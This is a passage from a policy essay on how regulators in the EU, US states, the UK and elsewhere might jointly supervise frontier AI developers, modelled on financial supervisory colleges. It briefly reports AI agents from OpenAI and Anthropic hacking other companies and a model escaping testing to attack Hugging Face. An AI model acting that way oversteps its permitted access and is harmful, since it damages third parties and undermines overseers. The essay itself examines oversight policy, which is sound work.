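A cloud partner may refuse to give a developer information, especially if the two are competitors, as Google and Anthropic are. Competition law can also restrict what rivals tell each other about matters such as prices, spare capacity and launch plans.

The partner could avoid much of this problem by sending its statement straight to the regulator. The developer would receive only what it needed for its assessment, such as the number of copies and the time needed to shut them down. But the developer would no longer have all the information, so the regulator would have to complete the assessment. This might be an advantage with outside testers. If two developers had accidents with the same tester, as Meta and Google did with Irregular, the regulator could notice the connection when neither developer could.

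The California Report considers it fairly safe for companies to give sensitive commercial information to a government that protects it well. It also warns that the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. A cloud provider's count of the model copies it holds would probably qualify, but its opinion on whether the model could cause a catastrophe might not. This is another reason to ask partners only for facts.

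The California Report suggests requiring developers to report accidents and other harm, and letting users report them voluntarily. A host that holds the weights resembles a developer more than an ordinary user, so requiring a statement from it seems justified, though requiring one from every customer would not be.

Developers would probably still oppose a group-wide duty as too burdensome. California responded to opposition to its current law by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The California Report points out that disclosure costs much less when a company already has the information and doesn't have to report it twice. A developer should already know who holds its weights, but it may never have worked out how long shutting down every copy would take.

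## Who could supervise an AI developer across borders?

A group-wide filing is only useful if a regulator reviews it. Cross-border insurance groups have supervisory colleges for this, but nobody has set one up for an AI developer. A college for OpenAI or Anthropic would bring together authorities with very different legal powers, including some with none.

### Authorities that can demand information

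The EU's AI Office probably has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require documents from providers of general-purpose models. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It also supervises AI systems that a provider, or another company in the provider's group, builds on the provider's own model, so it can examine both the company that trained a model and a sister company that turns it into a product.

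The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Some concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October because their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had hacked other companies. The Commission can fine a provider with inadequate safeguards up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

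Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company doesn't have to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. It is less clear whether the same applies to requests about models.

Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover models that are still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's view that the act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The companies could contest this interpretation in court.

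Among US state authorities, New York's new office has the broadest role. Large developers must register with it by 1 January 2027. It will review their safety frameworks with a new research centre at Binghamton University, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*). The emergency management offices in California and Illinois mostly receive the reports that their states' acts require.

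### Authorities that depend on consent

No federal agency has comparable powers over frontier developers. The main federal testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration has renamed AI "super intelligence". It works largely through research partnerships. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one that recently produced 600 chemistry questions for testing whether models give dangerous help.

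In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The announcement gave it no stated authority over developers and no role in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six companies had signed in September, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton has pointed to finance as a model, because regulators there, including the Federal Reserve, developed their risk models jointly with firms. But those regulators can also use statutory powers when cooperation fails.

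Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and tests models that developers agree to give it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between outside evaluators and the companies they assess. A government tester without legal powers may have a milder version of this problem, since a developer that dislikes its findings can offer less access next time.

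Other regulators can compel information for narrower purposes. For example, the European Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law, and its initial findings suggested that Microsoft had not gained lasting control (Borgogno and Perrazzelli, 2025, *From principles to practice*). A college would need similar evidence about control to decide which companies belonged to OpenAI's group.

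| Authority | Can it compel information from a developer? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, and it can evaluate models | Its reach over models in testing is disputed |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, through required filings and its own rules | Its act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Only the reports its act requires | No express power to demand a full risk assessment |
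| Illinois's emergency management agency | Only the reports its act requires | Audits start in 2028 |
| CAISSI | No | Relies on partnerships |
| Super Intelligence Force | No stated power | Its main task is to advise the president |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Relies on developers' consent |

### What they already share

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a standing international forum. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States, the UK and Japan but not China. The members changed its name in December 2025 and made the UK its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

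The network's members share testing methods and tools. They completed their first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's stated purpose doesn't include pooling developers' confidential reports or supervising individual companies.

Joint testing is closer to what a supervisory college does. In late 2024, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and compared results. But the developers took part voluntarily, and neither institute could have stopped a release.

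American states have fewer arrangements for sharing information with each other. New York's office may pass developers' risk assessments and incident reports from the public to other government authorities, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. But no published agreement requires New York to do so or another state to respond. No known agreement covers the exchange of confidential reports between these states and the EU's AI Office.

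State legislators cooperate on how states write AI laws, but supervision starts after those laws are written. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a federal freeze on state AI laws, and that some of them belong to a national task force on AI policy.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Neither government promised to share developers' files. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that it is still unclear what counts as an incident and who would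 be at each end of the channel.

Before the two presidents met again in November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release. Afterwards he said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An incident channel could still be valuable, because if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But such a channel is a tool of crisis diplomacy, and it can work without either government knowing much about how the company manages risk.

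### Proposals for closer supervision

Borgogno and Perrazzelli, of the Bank of Italy, think governments are unlikely to agree on common AI laws soon. They want supervisors to coordinate from the bottom up. Each country would first bring its own regulators together, because one model can raise problems for several of them. In finance, surveys suggest that nearly half of the third-party AI models in use come from three providers. A fault in one of these providers' models could concern financial supervisors, data protection authorities and competition agencies at once.

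Several countries already have such forums. Britain's covers data protection, competition, communications and financial conduct. A Dutch group of eight authorities discusses individual cases as well as policy. It had met ten times by late 2024. In France, ministers and heads of agencies meet every four months, and their technical staff meet every month. In 2023, Britain's forum launched an international network where these national bodies compare experience. Borgogno and Perrazzelli hope this cooperation will grow into a "community of practice" that shares knowledge, data and tools.

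This would build trust between regulators, which the Basel Committee found to matter at least as much as legal agreements. The proposal still falls short of a supervisory college, because the forums mostly deal with topics rather than individual companies, and no developer would have a lead authority or a joint assessment. In a shorter article, Borgogno and Perrazzelli suggest that dialogue is most promising between similar jurisdictions, such as the UK and the EU.

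*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would go much further than a supervisory college. Developers would need rigorous oversight to train models above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers' models, security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, a power no financial college has. Countries would also have to agree on the threshold, and the proposals the paper reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

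A more modest idea may be more useful in the short run. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would give a college the secure channel it needs, but the states would still have to decide who leads and what to do with the reports.

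### Are the conditions for a college in place?

A financial college depends on a lead authority with legal powers, a condition only partly met for AI developers. The obvious lead for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI would be an American federal regulator, but none has the necessary powers. California is home to several of these companies but has limited powers to question them. The AI Office can question them and restrict what they sell in Europe, but as a host supervisor it has little say over how an American parent sets budgets or chooses managers. For DeepSeek, the lead authority would have to be Chinese.

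The members of a college also need comparable secrecy laws. Insurance supervisors can rely on the IAIS to check each other's laws before they exchange confidential information, but AI authorities have no equivalent. If New York sent a risk assessment to a state with weaker protection, a journalist or a competitor might obtain it through a public records request. Criminals would also be interested in a report that describes how to get around a model's safeguards. A few authorities could solve this by negotiating an agreement, but so far the condition is not met.

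The prospects for a shared assessment are somewhat better, because developers will soon be sending similar documents to several authorities. Even a simple exchange between authorities would help. If a developer discovered an incident on 1 March that both New York's and California's laws cover, it would have to report it to New York within 72 hours, by 4 March, but would have until 16 March to report it to California. New York could pass the report on to California straight away.

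Agreeing on what the documents mean would be harder. Two institutes can get different results from the same test if they word the questions differently. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside a test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. A college could compare developers' claims and look for contradictions, but it couldn't yet produce anything as reliable as a joint figure for a bank's capital, so I think this condition is half met at best.

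There is also no rule for resolving disagreements. Suppose the AI Office wants three more months of testing for a new model and the American government wants it on sale now. Each would decide for its own territory, as supervisors do in a voluntary banking college. This is tolerable in banking, because extra capital in a Polish bank protects Polish depositors whatever happens elsewhere. But keeping a model off the European market would not protect a European hospital from an attacker who uses it in another country. AI authorities therefore need a way to settle disputes more than bank supervisors do, but they have weaker arrangements for doing so.

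### A lead state for AI

American insurance regulators have no federal lead, so they choose one state to coordinate. New York would be the strongest candidate for AI. Its office can make rules, has a register of developers and is allowed to share the information it receives. The office is also part of a department that already leads the supervision of AIG, so its colleagues know how a supervisory college works. The case for California is that many developers have their head offices there and its law has been in force for a year, while the case for Illinois is that it will have the audit reports.

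New York could read each developer's filings, ask follow-up questions on behalf of all three states and send the other two a summary. On the default schedule, a large developer will send California and New York a total of eight summaries a year on the risks from its internal use of models, so one agreed format would save work for both developers and states. Each state would keep its power to investigate and impose penalties.

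The arrangement would have less legal and institutional support than its insurance counterpart. The NAIC gives insurance regulators model laws, a handbook, a standard confidentiality agreement and an accreditation scheme, but AI regulators have none of these. An insurer's domestic state also licenses it and can restrict its business. No state licenses AI developers, so a lead state could coordinate questions but would have little power to act against a developer that answered them badly.

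### Secrecy, pre-emption and the home advantage

National security would limit what any American lead supervisor could share. The government might classify a test showing that a model can help make a chemical weapon, and state officials or foreign regulators may lack the clearance to read it. Even unclassified test questions lose their value as they spread, because a model may have seen them in training. Scale, which built the chemistry test with CAISI, withholds the test data for this reason. A college could share results and keep the questions secret, but then its members couldn't check the test.

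Federal pre-emption particularly threatens the lead state. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, rather than in Trahan's revised version, states could lose many of the reports they would bring to a college. The White House has also fought state laws without a federal statute. In February it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

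A federal law could help if it created a proper home supervisor. But Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and the Democratic majorities that Lau and colleagues report for the next Congress fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

The federal government also wants American developers to win. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. A home supervisor with that priority might hesitate to tell European regulators about a serious flaw in an American model, much as a bank's home supervisor may delay closing a bank whose losses would mostly fall abroad. European regulators may be more willing to delay the model, because the cost would fall largely on an American company.

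The task force could still recommend something stricter. Under its charter, it is to consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be around the start of February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement.

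### The case for acting alone

There is good reason to let each regulator work separately, because nobody yet knows whether registration, public frameworks or audits will reduce risk most. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, calls the states "laboratories of democracy", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A supervisory college could settle on one method before anyone had compared the alternatives.

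Acting alone can also be quicker. The AI Office sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers, without needing another government's consent. Regulators who rely on a lead supervisor may stop examining a company themselves, as European authorities largely did with AIG Financial Products.

Separate regulators can each miss a pattern, such as two developers having accidents with the same outside tester. This is a better objection to dividing supervision than the usual one, which is cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. His argument is less persuasive for frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to large developers. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

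These arguments mostly favour independent decisions, and regulators can share information while still deciding independently. New York, California and Illinois could begin by exchanging incident reports about one developer. The AI Office could join once they had all agreed on secrecy rules, and the UK's institute could advise on the technical evidence. This would be a very small college, and it would still lack a lead supervisor with authority over the developer's parent company.
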